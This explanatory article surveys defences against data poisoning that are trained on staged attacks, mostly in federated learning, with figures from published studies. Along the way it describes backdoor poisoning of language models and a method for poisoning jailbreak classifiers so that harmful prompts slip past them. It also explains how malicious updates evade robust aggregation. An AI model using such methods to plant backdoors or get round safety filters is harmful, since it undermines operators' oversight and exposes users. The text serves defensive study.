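# Training defences against data poisoning on simulated attacks

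## Poisoning attacks and the idea of a pseudo-attack

Data poisoning is tampering with a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Attackers can do this because developers train on web pages, product ratings, photographs and phone records that other people produced, and nobody checks all of it first. When many parties train one model together, an attacker can instead tamper with the numerical updates to the model that a participant sends in, which researchers call model poisoning.

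Some defences against data poisoning learn from pseudo-attacks, which are attacks that the defender stages. The defender poisons its own data or a simulated copy of its own system, records the damage, and uses the record to train a detector or a more robust model. The argument for this extra work is that a real attacker needs little poisoned data and that simpler defences fail.

### How little poison is enough

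Researchers used to measure the poison in a language model's training text as a percentage of the whole. By that measure large models looked fairly safe, since even 0.1% of their text is more than an attacker could plausibly plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether the percentage is what matters. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In the main runs every model got about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

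The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary prose, then a short trigger word, then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the association would write normally until the trigger appeared in a prompt, then produce gibberish. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not reliably at any size with 100. The team measured its success by the increase in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 already means visibly degraded text, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

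The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the shorter stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The team trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them, and success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on the amount of clean data. In a separate test, a trigger switched the model's output from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. In its account of the work, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

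This finding concerns hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. General damage still depends on the share of poison. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that the loss of quality on clean text follows roughly a power law in the fraction of corrupted tokens. Later training can also remove much of the poison's effect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attack through posts in public online discussions. Poisoning 0.1% of tokens this way raised a 65-million-parameter model's preference for the attacker's favoured answer from 55.3% to 73.9%. Instruction tuning left about 40% of the effect in that model, and less than 15% in models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

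Cost is not a major obstacle to poisoning attacks. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of images and captions, costs about $60.

### What attackers want

The crudest aim is to lower the model's accuracy in general, which is called an untargeted attack. The drawback for the attacker, as *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) points out, is that the operator sees accuracy fall and can start blocking participants to find the culprit. A second aim is to cause a wrong answer on one chosen input, such as making a face-recognition system take one particular person for another, while everything else works as before. The third aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that occurs only when a trigger appears in the input. In an image classifier, the trigger might be a small square in the top left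 corner, and any picture that carries it receives the label the attacker picked.

Real attacks can fall between these aims. In label flipping, attackers change the labels on their own training examples but otherwise follow the training procedure, which requires no knowledge of the model. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) had malicious participants relabel dogs as cats in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. When 40% of participants were malicious, the model recognised none of the dogs, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

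An operator who watched only accuracy could easily mistake that for noise, so researchers report two numbers. Accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants; for a backdoor, this is the share of inputs with the trigger that receive the attacker's label. A good defence keeps accuracy high and the attack success rate low. Even a clean model can have an attack success rate above zero. On a task with ten equally common classes, for example, the rate will be about 10% if the attacked inputs include some that truly belong to the target class.

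### One round of federated learning

Much of the research on pseudo-attacks comes from federated learning, in which many clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, train a shared model without handing over their data. Google's Gboard keyboard learned next-word prediction this way. Training proceeds in rounds, which *Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation* (Wan and Chen, 2021) describes as follows.

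1. The server sends the current global model, a long vector of parameters θ, to the clients.
2. Client i trains the model on its own data, arrives at new parameters θᵢ, and returns the update xᵢ = θᵢ − θ.
3. The server combines the updates with an aggregation rule g and changes the global model: θ ← θ + g(x₁, …, xₙ).

The server sends the new θ to the clients and the next round begins. It never sees the clients' data, so it can learn about an attack only from the vectors xᵢ. How much harm a bad vector can do depends on the choice of g.

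The simplest g is the average. Suppose the model has one parameter and there are ten clients, of which nine are honest and send about +1, while the tenth is an attacker and sends −20. The average is about (9 − 20) / 10 = −1.1, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction even though nine of the ten clients sent the right one. The attacker could move it much further by sending −2,000. The median, the middle of the sorted values, stays at about +1 whatever the attacker sends.

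A careful attacker avoids extreme values. Honest clients send different values because their data differ, which makes a malicious value within their range harder to detect. Suppose seven honest clients send 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8, which average 1.0, and three attackers each send 0.3. The attackers' values lie inside the honest range, but they lower the median of all ten values to 0.7. The unprotected average is 0.79, which is closer to the honest average than the median is.

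One such round only slows training down. But attackers can do the same to every parameter in every round, and Baruch and colleagues worked out how far they can go. If 24 of 50 workers are corrupt, the attackers can control the median when at least two honest workers submit values further from the mean than theirs. If honest values follow a normal distribution, this is very likely as long as the attackers stay within 1.75 standard deviations of the mean. In experiments, corrupting a fifth of the workers was enough to degrade a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50%, or to plant backdoors that left accuracy intact.

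### Fixed rules as a defence

The median, which the server applies to each parameter separately, is one of five fixed rules that serve as standard baselines. To compute the trimmed mean, also for each parameter, the server discards a set number of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Discarding three from each end of the ten values above gives a trimmed mean of 0.675.

Krum keeps one client's update and discards the rest. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of suspected attackers. It then keeps the update with the smallest total. In the example, the server counts five neighbours and selects an attacker's update, because the attackers' three identical values form a tight cluster. The result is 0.3.

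In norm clipping, the server shrinks any update longer than a set limit to that limit, then averages the updates. A limit of 2 would turn −20 into −2 and leave 0.3 unchanged.

FLTrust relies on root data, a small trusted dataset that the server holds. The server computes its own update from this data and weights each client's update by how closely its direction agrees with the server's. Updates that point the opposite way get no weight. The server also rescales every client's update to the length of its own update, so a client gains nothing by sending a huge one.

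In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 15 attacks against 17 defences under the same conditions. Their averages for the five rules and the plain mean appear below. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, is easier to classify than CIFAR-10.

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST | Accuracy under model poisoning, CIFAR-10 | Attack success rate under data poisoning, MNIST |
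|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% |

On MNIST, Krum and the trimmed mean do worse against model poisoning than using no defence. FLTrust has the best result in every column, but it needs trusted data that resembles the clients' data.

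The averages also don't show how strongly accuracy depends on the similarity of the clients' data. In one MNIST setting, the median kept 91.9% accuracy under model poisoning when all clients had the same mix of digits, but 52.3% when the mixes differed. In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) explain, in line with the toy example, that dissimilar data spread out the honest updates, so malicious ones can pass as normal variation.

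Backdoors are a separate weakness. In *Meta Stackelberg Game*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked a CIFAR-10 system with a backdoor. Both the trimmed mean and FLTrust kept accuracy at 70% or slightly more, about what the system reached with no attack, but the attack success rate was 100% against both. FLTrust's good results in the benchmark therefore do not extend to every backdoor. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to these rules being designed to stop untargeted attacks.

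### Attacks that recur in the experiments

Five attacks recur, both as pseudo-attacks in training and as real attacks in testing. Three aim to lower the model's accuracy, and two plant backdoors.

- The omniscient attack, in Wan and Chen's version, is the simplest. Each attacker computes its update and multiplies it by −1. Despite the name, this version requires no knowledge of other clients. Zhang and colleagues list the same idea as sign flipping.
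- Inner product manipulation (IPM) comes from Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*. The attackers estimate the average honest update and send a negative multiple of it, so that the combined result points away from the true direction. Many robust rules guarantee only that their result stays within some distance of the honest average. Late in training that average is close to zero, and a result can be near it and still have the wrong sign. Xie and colleagues give a one-number case: honest values of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 average +0.1, two attackers send −4 and −2, and the median is −0.1.
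- Local model poisoning (LMP) treats the attack as an optimisation problem. In each round the attackers work out which way the global model would move without them, then search for updates that push it as far as possible the other way and still get past the aggregation rule. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, used it to raise the error rate of a digit classifier under Krum from 0.11 to 0.75.
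- The single-pattern backdoor (BFL, in Li and colleagues' shorthand) has every malicious client stamp the same trigger on its training images and change their labels to the target.
- The distributed backdoor attack (DBA) cuts the trigger into pieces, four in Li and colleagues' experiments, and gives each malicious client one piece. The clients' updates then look less alike, which defeats defences that search for groups of suspiciously similar clients. At test time the attacker shows the whole trigger.

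An attacker can tune the settings of each of these attacks, such as the size of the negative multiple or the position of the trigger. *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for such experiments, includes versions of IPM and of Baruch and colleagues' attack that adjust their strength to the updates in each round.

### From fixed rules to pseudo-attacks

Each fixed rule relies on its designer's guess about what a malicious update looks like, whether extreme in some parameter, far from its neighbours, too long, or pointing the wrong way. An attacker who knows the guess can work around it. A defence trained on pseudo-attacks instead learns the warning signs from examples. These systems vary considerably in detail but follow the same steps.

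1. Choose the attacks. Li and colleagues describe an attack type by its aim, its method and its configuration, which covers details such as the trigger and the target label. The set of types that the defender decides to include is the attack domain.
2. Simulate them. The defender runs the training process, or a small imitation of it, with some of the data or clients under hostile control.
3. Label the results. The defender knows which updates, examples or models it poisoned.
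4. Train on them, so that the defence learns to tell the poisoned from the clean or to do well in spite of the poison.
5. Deploy the trained defence in the real system, against attackers whose methods are unknown.

The third step is the main benefit of staging an attack. In a live system nobody tells the server which clients were malicious, so it has no labelled examples to learn from. Wan and Chen created labelled examples by running federated training on the server's own test data under each attack, keeping every update and marking it genuine or corrupted. They then used these examples to train a neural network to aggregate updates. They suggest that when a new attack appears, an operator could simulate it, retrain the network and send out the result like a security patch. Other defenders label whole models as clean or poisoned. With language models, some defenders plant a backdoor of their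 own to remove one they cannot find.

A defence can also learn from honest behaviour alone and treat departures from it as suspect. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that assumes no attacker is present for the first rounds of training. In those rounds, it groups the incoming updates by direction, takes the dense central group as honest, and fits a normal distribution to the similarity scores within it. In later rounds, the server leaves out any update whose score falls too far from that distribution.

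Such a detector needs no list of attacks, and it could in principle catch one that nobody has thought of. But it does need those clean opening rounds, and an attacker who joins on the first day can influence the standard by which the server later judges updates. The detector learns how much honest updates vary, so an attacker who stays within that variation is hard to detect, as with the ten clients above. Examples of attacks can help here, because a classifier trained on both honest and malicious updates may find combinations of parameters that distinguish the malicious ones even when no single value looks odd. Whether those combinations also reveal a real attack of another type depends on the attack domain. Li and colleagues allow for attacks from outside their domain, but presume that such an attack will resemble one of the types within it.

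## Building the simulation: data, clients and attackers

Because the server sees only the clients' updates, a defender who wants to stage attacks in advance has to simulate the training data, the clients, and attackers with their own aims and methods. Li and colleagues do this in their meta-Stackelberg defence of October 2024. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it; here the server commits to a way of combining updates, and the attackers respond. Finding a good strategy takes too long while real clients wait, so the defender learns one in simulation first, then adjusts it during the opening rounds of real training.

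### Expanding a hundred images

The simulation starts from root data, as FLTrust does. Li and colleagues give the server 100 images for MNIST and 200 for CIFAR-10, drawn at random from all the clients' data. That is one in 600 of the MNIST training images and one in 250 of the CIFAR-10 training images, far too few to supply a system of simulated clients.

The defender first expands them by making altered copies, for example by rotating the images or changing their colours, until it has 5,000 images for MNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10. It then trains a generative model on the copies that can produce as many new images as the simulation needs. For MNIST this model is a conditional GAN, which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random noise and a requested label into an image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from those in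 the training set. For CIFAR-10 it is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image.

These images are poor training data. A model trained on generated MNIST digits reached 56.8% accuracy, against 90.2% for ordinary federated learning with real clients and no attack. For CIFAR-10 the figures were 38.3% and 70.8%. Training on the root data alone was worse still, with 41.3% on MNIST and 26.0% on CIFAR-10. The defender can accept low accuracy because it never deploys the models it trains in the simulation. It keeps only the defence policy, which sets the strength of the server's protections in each round.

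The quality of the root data still matters. Li and colleagues tested this on MNIST by running the finished defence against IPM, the attack that sends a negative multiple of the estimated honest update. They varied the number of root images and, separately, the share that were zeros, and measured accuracy after 250 rounds.

| Root data | Accuracy under IPM |
|---|---|
| 100 images, all digits equally likely | 89.5% |
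| 60 images, all digits equally likely | 85.5% |
| 20 images, all digits equally likely | 69.0% |
| 100 images, 40% zeros | 86.1% |
| 100 images, 70% zeros | 75.7% |

With 100 balanced images, the defence came within a percentage point of the accuracy that plain averaging reached with no attack. The two large drops occurred with sets that were missing digits. The set of 20 images happened to contain no 1s or 5s, and the set with 70% zeros contained no 3s. The defence could eventually learn about the missing digits from real clients' updates, but it adapted more slowly from a poor start. Because the random seeds were fixed, the test does not show how much accuracy varies between draws of root images.

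It is harder to say where a server would get root data. The main experiments assume that it has a fair sample of the clients' data. In an appendix, Li and colleagues instead have the server reconstruct 200 images from the updates of the first 20 rounds, by searching for images that would have produced those updates. Clients don't have to hand over data, but the server ends up with approximate copies of their private images, which federated learning is supposed to prevent. To protect privacy, Li and colleagues distort images reconstructed during real training. They also suggest public datasets and volunteers, such as the trusted testers who accept weaker privacy terms from companies like Google and Mozilla. Fang and colleagues object that a server can rarely know how its clients' data are distributed, and that holding a sample of the data may breach the clients' privacy.

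### Ten clients in place of a hundred

The simulated system has fewer clients than the real one in the experiments (10 instead of 100) and runs for fewer rounds, which saves computing time.

The defender must also decide how much the data should differ between simulated clients. Li and colleagues control this with a number q. They divide the clients into ten groups, one for each class, and send each training image to the group for its class with probability q. Otherwise the image goes to one of the other nine groups at random. At q = 0.1, every group gets the same mix. At their default of q = 0.5, half of the 7s go to one group and about 5.6% go to each of the others.

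A real server does not know q or the number of attackers, but it can simulate a range. In one experiment, the defender trained against LMP, the attack that optimises its updates against the aggregation rule, with 5% to 50% of clients malicious, and the real system then had 20%, 30% or 40%. In another, it varied q from 0.1 to 1 in simulation, and the real q was 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. In every case, the defence kept MNIST accuracy higher than Krum or a combination of norm clipping and the median did. The real values were always well inside the simulated range, so these results support simulating a wide range but do not show what happens when the real value falls outside it.

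### Describing an attack

To specify the attackers that the defender simulates, Li and colleagues write the objective, method and settings of each malicious client as a triple (ω₁, ω₂, ω₃). The objective is either untargeted or targeted. The settings cover the trigger, the target label, the method's numerical parameters and what the attacker knows about the system.

The attack type is the full list of triples, one for each malicious client, so it can describe mixed attacks. For example, five clients might have the triple (targeted, single-pattern backdoor, one fixed trigger and the label "truck"), while ten others have (untargeted, IPM, a negative multiple of 2). Mixed attacks are a problem for fixed defences because a setting that stops one attack can be wrong for the other.

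The settings cause most of the difficulty. There are only two objectives and a manageable number of published methods, but with just 20 triggers and ten target labels, a single backdoor method has 200 versions. The defender also has to decide how often each type of attack should appear in the simulation. Li and colleagues suggest including every reported method at its past frequency. That is a reasonable starting point, though past frequency is weak evidence of what an attacker who reads the same literature will do.

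### What the defender knows

Li and colleagues distinguish white-box from black-box simulation. In a white-box simulation, the defender knows how many clients are malicious, what types of attack they use and how much the clients' data differ. It lacks only the clients' data, so it uses data from the generative model instead. In a black-box simulation, the defender knows none of this and assumes the worst case consistent with a rough estimate.

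In an earlier version of the work, *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning (Technical Report)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) assumed that the defender has partial knowledge, in the form of upper limits on the share of malicious clients and on the differences among the clients' data. An operator could plausibly estimate these limits, but would learn the exact numbers and attack types only after an investigation.

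The terms "white-box" and "black-box" don't fully describe what each defender knew. In the 2024 backdoor experiments, the white-box defender also knew the trigger and the target label and trained on the clients' real data. Li and colleagues treat those results as an upper bound that may not be practical. Their black-box defender still knew something about the attack. In one experiment it knew the trigger but not the target label, and in the other the reverse.

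### Replacing the unknown label and trigger

A simulated backdoor attacker needs a target label to aim for. If the defender does not know the real one, it uses the label that is easiest to attack. For each possible label c, the defender computes

L(c) = the model's average loss on images with the trigger, if c counts as the right answer.

The loss L(c) is low when the model readily gives the answer c, and the simulated attacker's score is based on the smallest L(c). Suppose L is 2.9 for "frog", 1.6 for "ship", 0.7 for "truck" and higher for everything else. The simulation treats "truck" as the target because the model is already closest to giving that answer. This is a cautious assumption, since a real attacker who wanted "frog" would have a harder task. L(c) is averaged over poisoned images only, so the defender does not need to know what share of each malicious client's data carries the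 trigger. For attacks that mix backdoors with untargeted poisoning, the attacker's score also rises with the model's loss on ordinary data.

The easiest label can change as the model trains, and it may not be the one the real attacker wants. The defender may therefore be well prepared for a strong attack aimed at the wrong label.

When the trigger is unknown, Li and colleagues train GAN-based attack models to alter images so that the backdoor is as effective as possible. They call the results worst-case triggers, but they are "worst" only in how well the attack succeeds in the simulation, and a real trigger may look quite different. In their test, the real attacker stamped a fixed pattern on its images, and the backdoor still worked almost half the time against a defence trained only on generated triggers.

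### Trained attackers as stand-ins for unknown ones

The simulation still needs an attack method. Li and colleagues train the simulated attackers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually favours the actions that lead to the highest total reward. An attacker's reward is higher when the global model does worse at its proper task or better at the backdoor. Li and colleagues give three reasons for using such attackers as stand-ins for real ones.

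1. A trained attacker plans over many rounds, whereas methods such as IPM and LMP look only at the current one. Planning makes it stronger.
2. In principle it can send any update at all, so it can imitate any other attack with the same aim.
3. It can combine existing attacks, with reinforcement learning used to tune their settings.

The defender trains against the strongest attackers, those that know the defence. Li, Xu and colleagues argued in 2023 that a defence that withstands these attackers could also protect against weaker ones. The 2024 paper limits the claim to weaker attacks "with similar objectives". This limit matters because a server can be very good at stopping attempts to lower accuracy and still miss a simple backdoor, as FLTrust did in the experiments described earlier. The simulation therefore includes both attackers trained to lower accuracy and attackers trained to plant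 backdoors.

The second reason is weaker in practice. A modern neural network has millions of parameters, and a program cannot learn to choose them all by trial and error. Li and colleagues reduce the attacker's choice in each round to three numbers, and all malicious clients under one attacker take the same action. The attacker observes only the last two hidden layers of the global model. These simplifications make the simulation practical to run, but the trained attackers can no longer imitate every possible update. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how well they stand in for an unknown method.

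### Synthetic material without simulated attackers

Five newer defences also have the server create synthetic material, but none of them simulates an attacker. Four generate data for testing the clients' models, and FoundationFL generates extra updates. Like GShield, these defences need no attack domain but must assume something about how malicious and honest clients differ.

*Robust Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (Zafar, Teixeira and Toor, 2025) proposes a defence that uses a conditional GAN but no real images. The current global model replaces the discriminator and stays fixed. A generator produces images for each label and adjusts them until the global model assigns them that label. The images may not look like the clients' data, but they reflect the boundaries the model has learned between classes. The server then tests each client's model on these images and excludes the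 models that score badly.

This works very well against attacks that lower the model's overall accuracy. On MNIST, with similar data at every client and 30% of clients malicious, one version kept accuracy at 99% against random noise, label flipping and sign flipping, while accuracy with plain averaging fell to between 10% and 15%. Backdoors are much harder to catch, since a model with a backdoor behaves normally on images without the trigger. A version that accepts only clients scoring above the median held the attack success rate on MNIST to 0% with 10% malicious clients and 1% with 20%, but the rate rose to 99% with 30% malicious clients. On CIFAR-10 it was 53% with only 10% malicious clients. The method also needs a trustworthy global model to start from. Zafar and colleagues suggest a pre-trained model, a first phase with trusted clients only, or a robust aggregation rule in the early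 rounds.

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SafeFL, which derives its test data from the history of the global model. In the first rounds, the server groups the clients' models by similarity and averages only the largest group. It stores the resulting sequence of global models and constructs a small dataset on which training would follow roughly the same path. Malicious models tend to have a higher loss on this data. One version of SafeFL accepts the clients whose loss is below the median, so it rejects about half of them even when nobody is attacking. Another version clusters clients by loss, which avoids this fixed quota.

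Other designs fit the synthetic data to the task. *GuardFed* (2025) generates rows of tabular data with a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that describes each column separately and then how the columns vary together. The server uses these rows to give each client an honesty score that reflects both fairness and deviation, because the attacks try to make the model unfair as well as inaccurate. In *FedFG* (2026), the server generates features, the internal representations that a classifier works on, and checks whether each client's classifier labels them correctly. The generator is a weighted average of what the clients upload, so an attacker has some influence on the test, but clients that scored badly in earlier rounds get less weight.

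### Synthetic updates in FoundationFL

FoundationFL, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025, works with client updates rather than data, adding copies of one client's update before the server takes the median or trimmed mean. The copies are meant to make the set of updates more uniform, so that malicious updates are harder to disguise as normal variation. In each round the server does the following.

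1. For every parameter, it finds the largest and smallest values that any client sent. These form two extreme vectors, g_max and g_min.
2. It gives each client i the score sᵢ = min(‖gᵢ − g_max‖, ‖gᵢ − g_min‖), the distance from the client's update gᵢ to the nearer extreme.
3. It picks the update with the highest score and adds copies of it, by default half as many as there are clients.
4. It applies the median or trimmed mean to the enlarged set.

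In the earlier example with one parameter, seven honest clients sent 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8, and three attackers each sent 0.3, which pulled the median down to 0.7. The value 1.0 is 0.8 away from both extremes, 0.2 and 1.8, and every other value is closer to one of them, so the server adds five copies of 1.0. The median of the 15 values is then 1.0, the same as the honest clients' average. The trimmed mean, with three values removed from each end, rises from 0.675 to about 0.86.

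In experiments on MNIST with 20% malicious clients, the plain median had an error rate of 23% under an attack designed against the trimmed mean and median. With the synthetic updates, the error rate was 5%, the same as for averaging with no attack. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records with 100 classes, the synthetic updates reduced the error rate under the same attack from 48% to 24%, so the protection was incomplete.

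When Fang and colleagues drew synthetic updates from a normal distribution fitted to all the clients' updates, instead of copying a selected client update, the error rate under several attacks rose to about 90%. Using the selected update alone, without the median or trimmed mean, also failed badly under two attacks. The selected update can contain extreme values in some parameters, so the median or trimmed mean is still needed to remove them. The mathematical guarantee for FoundationFL assumes that the server computes its synthetic updates from clean data, which the method itself does not require.

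### When attackers supply the examples

Li and colleagues program their simulated attackers using published methods and reinforcement learning. A defender can instead collect attacks seen in real use and generate variations on them. This keeps the simulated attacks up to date, but it gives attackers some control over the defender's training data.

The clearest evidence comes from classifiers that detect harmful prompts. Companies that run language models often use them to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. In 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed Rapid Response, a framework for keeping these classifiers up to date. When a new jailbreak gets past the classifier, a separate language model writes several variations of it, and the operator trains the classifier on them. Anthropic has adopted the framework in its safeguards.

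In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can tamper with this process through the jailbreaks it submits. The attacker in their experiments could not touch the harmless examples or change any labels, but poisoning 1% of the classifier's training set was enough. Each submitted jailbreak led to about three training examples, so the attacker needed only 18 jailbreaks to poison 1% of a 6,000-example set.

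The attacks had two aims. One was to make the classifier block harmless prompts of a chosen kind, such as multiple-choice questions or prompts that mention a particular company's product. The poisoned classifier blocked up to 100% of the targeted prompts but still let most other harmless prompts through. The other aim was to plant a backdoor that lets harmful prompts pass, and the classifier missed up to 96% of harmful prompts that used it. The backdoor worked even on types of jailbreak that the operator had just trained the classifier to recognise.

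Huang and colleagues tested only text classifiers of this kind, so their figures do not apply to federated learning, but a similar weakness may exist there. During real training, the meta-Stackelberg defence can reconstruct images and triggers from clients' updates, some of which come from attackers, and add them to its practice material. Pseudo-attacks that the defender writes from published descriptions avoid this risk, but they can be out of date by the time a new attack appears.

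## Training an aggregation rule on simulated malicious updates

A defender that simulates attacks can label every update as honest or corrupted. The most direct use of these labels is to train the aggregation rule itself, as Wan and Chen did in 2021 with attack-adaptive aggregation.

### From simulated rounds to training examples

The method requires the server to hold its own dataset, separate from the clients' data. The server divides this dataset unevenly among simulated clients, makes some of them malicious and runs federated training as usual. For each attack, Wan and Chen ran the simulation three times. They trained the aggregation rule on the updates from two runs and used the third to check the result.

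The defender knows which clients it corrupted, so in every round it can average only the honest updates. Wan and Chen call this average the robust mean. A perfect aggregation rule would return it, and training adjusts the rule to bring its output as close to the robust mean as possible.

The updates are too long to use directly. ResNet-18, the image classifier in the CIFAR-10 experiments, has about 11 million parameters, and a round produces only ten updates. A network trained on the raw vectors could easily fit accidental differences between them. Wan and Chen therefore shorten the updates by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most and describes each vector by its position along those directions. Ten vectors need at most ten directions, so ten numbers per layer can describe each client's update while preserving all the differences between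 updates.

Analysing each layer separately also makes it harder to hide an attack. Suppose the defence tolerates a deviation of d in each of 25 layers. The total deviation could then be as large as √25 × d, or 5d. If the defence checked only the total, an attacker could put all 5d into the one layer that matters for its attack. Checking each layer limits the attacker to d in that layer.

### Scoring and weighting the clients

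The trained rule works as follows.

1. Take the median of the updates, parameter by parameter, as a first estimate q of the robust mean.
2. Give each update xᵢ the score sᵢ = Q(q)·K(xᵢ) / (‖Q(q)‖ ‖K(xᵢ)‖). Q and K are encoders, small two-layer neural networks that turn a vector into another vector. The score is the cosine of the angle between their outputs, so it ranges from −1 to +1.
3. Turn the scores into weights: wᵢ = exp(c sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(c sⱼ). The constant c controls how strongly a difference in score affects the weight.
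4. Set any weight below ε/n to zero, where n is the number of clients and ε is a second constant.
5. Compute a new estimate q = Σ wᵢxᵢ and go back to step 2. Wan and Chen trained with five passes.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of attention, the mechanism today's language models are built on. Training on the simulated attacks changes only the encoders Q and K. The aim is for honest updates to score near +1 and corrupted ones near −1. But the training penalty depends on the distance between the final estimate and the robust mean, so misjudging a client adds little to the penalty if it barely changes the average.

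Wan and Chen chose c = 10 and ε = 0.5 after trying a range of values. Suppose that three of ten clients are attackers and that every honest client scores 0.95. If the attackers score 0.80, each gets a weight of 0.029 and each honest client gets 0.130. The cutoff is 0.5/10 = 0.05, so the server removes the attackers. If the attackers score 0.90, each gets a weight of 0.069 and stays in. Together they keep about 21% of the total weight, not much less than the 30% they would have in a plain average. The server removes attackers who score below about 0.86, so the encoders need to separate them from honest clients by about 0.09 but don't need to push their scores anywhere near −1.

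The server does not rescale the remaining weights after removing clients. In the first case the honest weights add up to 0.91, so the global model moves in the right direction but 9% less far than the honest average would move it.

The cutoff is needed because an exponential is never zero. An attacker that scored −1 in this example would still have a weight of about 0.0000000005, and could offset this by sending an update billions of times longer than the others. The constant c determines how far below the honest clients the attackers must score before the server removes them. With c = 1, they would have to score 0.89 lower.

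According to Wan and Chen, a single pass is enough to reject attackers, and further passes mainly make the honest clients' weights more equal.

### Results against a backdoor

In the main backdoor experiment, ten clients trained a CIFAR-10 classifier for 30 rounds. The attackers stamped a pattern of small red bars in the top left corner of their images and changed the labels to the target class. The table compares the learned rule with four others, including FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other.

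| Aggregation rule | Attack success, 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers | Average attack success | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 57.37% | 81.87% | 86.03% | 91.02% | 79.07% | 70.28% |
| Median | 40.33% | 73.96% | 87.13% | 90.19% | 72.90% | 65.28% |
| Krum | 9.78% | 36.34% | 71.94% | 98.64% | 54.18% | 58.75% |
| FoolsGold | 67.75% | 14.30% | 39.24% | 44.77% | 41.52% | 69.14% |
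| Attack-adaptive | 6.78% | 5.64% | 6.29% | 13.03% | 7.94% | 68.62% |

Even a clean model would have an attack success rate of roughly 10% here, so with up to three attackers the learned rule removed essentially all of the backdoor's effect. It reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points compared with plain averaging.

Results were similar on the other image datasets, although MNIST was a weak test because the backdoor hardly worked there, even against plain averaging, unless four clients attacked. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder task, the learned rule had an average attack success rate of 1.86% and an accuracy of 68.01%. Krum had a lower attack success rate, 0.47%, but its accuracy was only 42.02% because it used so few of the clients. The learned rule also helped against the omniscient attack, in which attackers reverse the sign of their updates. When four of ten clients did this while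 training a film-review classifier, Wan and Chen's rule was the only one in the comparison that still worked.

These figures were measured under favourable conditions. In the CIFAR-10 backdoor tests, the defender had trained on the same backdoor that the attackers used. When the trigger was altered, the rule still coped with one or two attackers in ten, but it was no longer reliable against three or four.

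Wan and Chen also removed parts of the rule one at a time on CIFAR-10. Replacing attention with an ordinary neural network raised the average attack success rate from 7.94% to 77.53%, about the same as having no defence. The ordinary network had learned a particular order of clients and failed when the attackers arrived in a different one. The attention rule scores every client with the same two encoders, so their order doesn't matter. Removing the constant c raised the rate to 61.41%. Removing the cutoff raised it to 15.92%, with most of the increase coming from the runs with four attackers, where the rate was 32.30%.

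### Which layers revealed the attack

A trained encoder can also show which parts of the model an attack affects. Wan and Chen measured the importance of each input to K by adding up the sizes of the weights attached to it in the encoder's first layer. They first tested this on artificial data in which each example had ten vectors of 30 numbers, and the outliers differed from the rest only in the first ten numbers. The trained network visibly separated the outliers, which principal component analysis alone did not, and its largest weights were on those first ten numbers.

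Wan and Chen then applied the measure to the network they had trained against the CIFAR-10 backdoor, summing the importance over each layer of the classifier. ResNet-18 processes an image in four stages, and downsampling layers shrink the image between stages. Three of the four highest-ranked sets of parameters belonged to the downsampling layers at the start of the third and fourth stages. The other was a set of bias terms near the end of the fourth stage. A designer might well have searched for the attack in earlier layers, because the trigger was only three pixels by seven, small enough for those layers to cover.

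The raw updates supported this result. In one downsampling layer, the attackers' updates contained two strips of unusually large values, corresponding to two of the layer's channels. Under plain averaging, the same strips gradually appeared in the honest clients' updates, because those clients started each round from a poisoned model. The strips did not appear in the honest updates under the learned rule.

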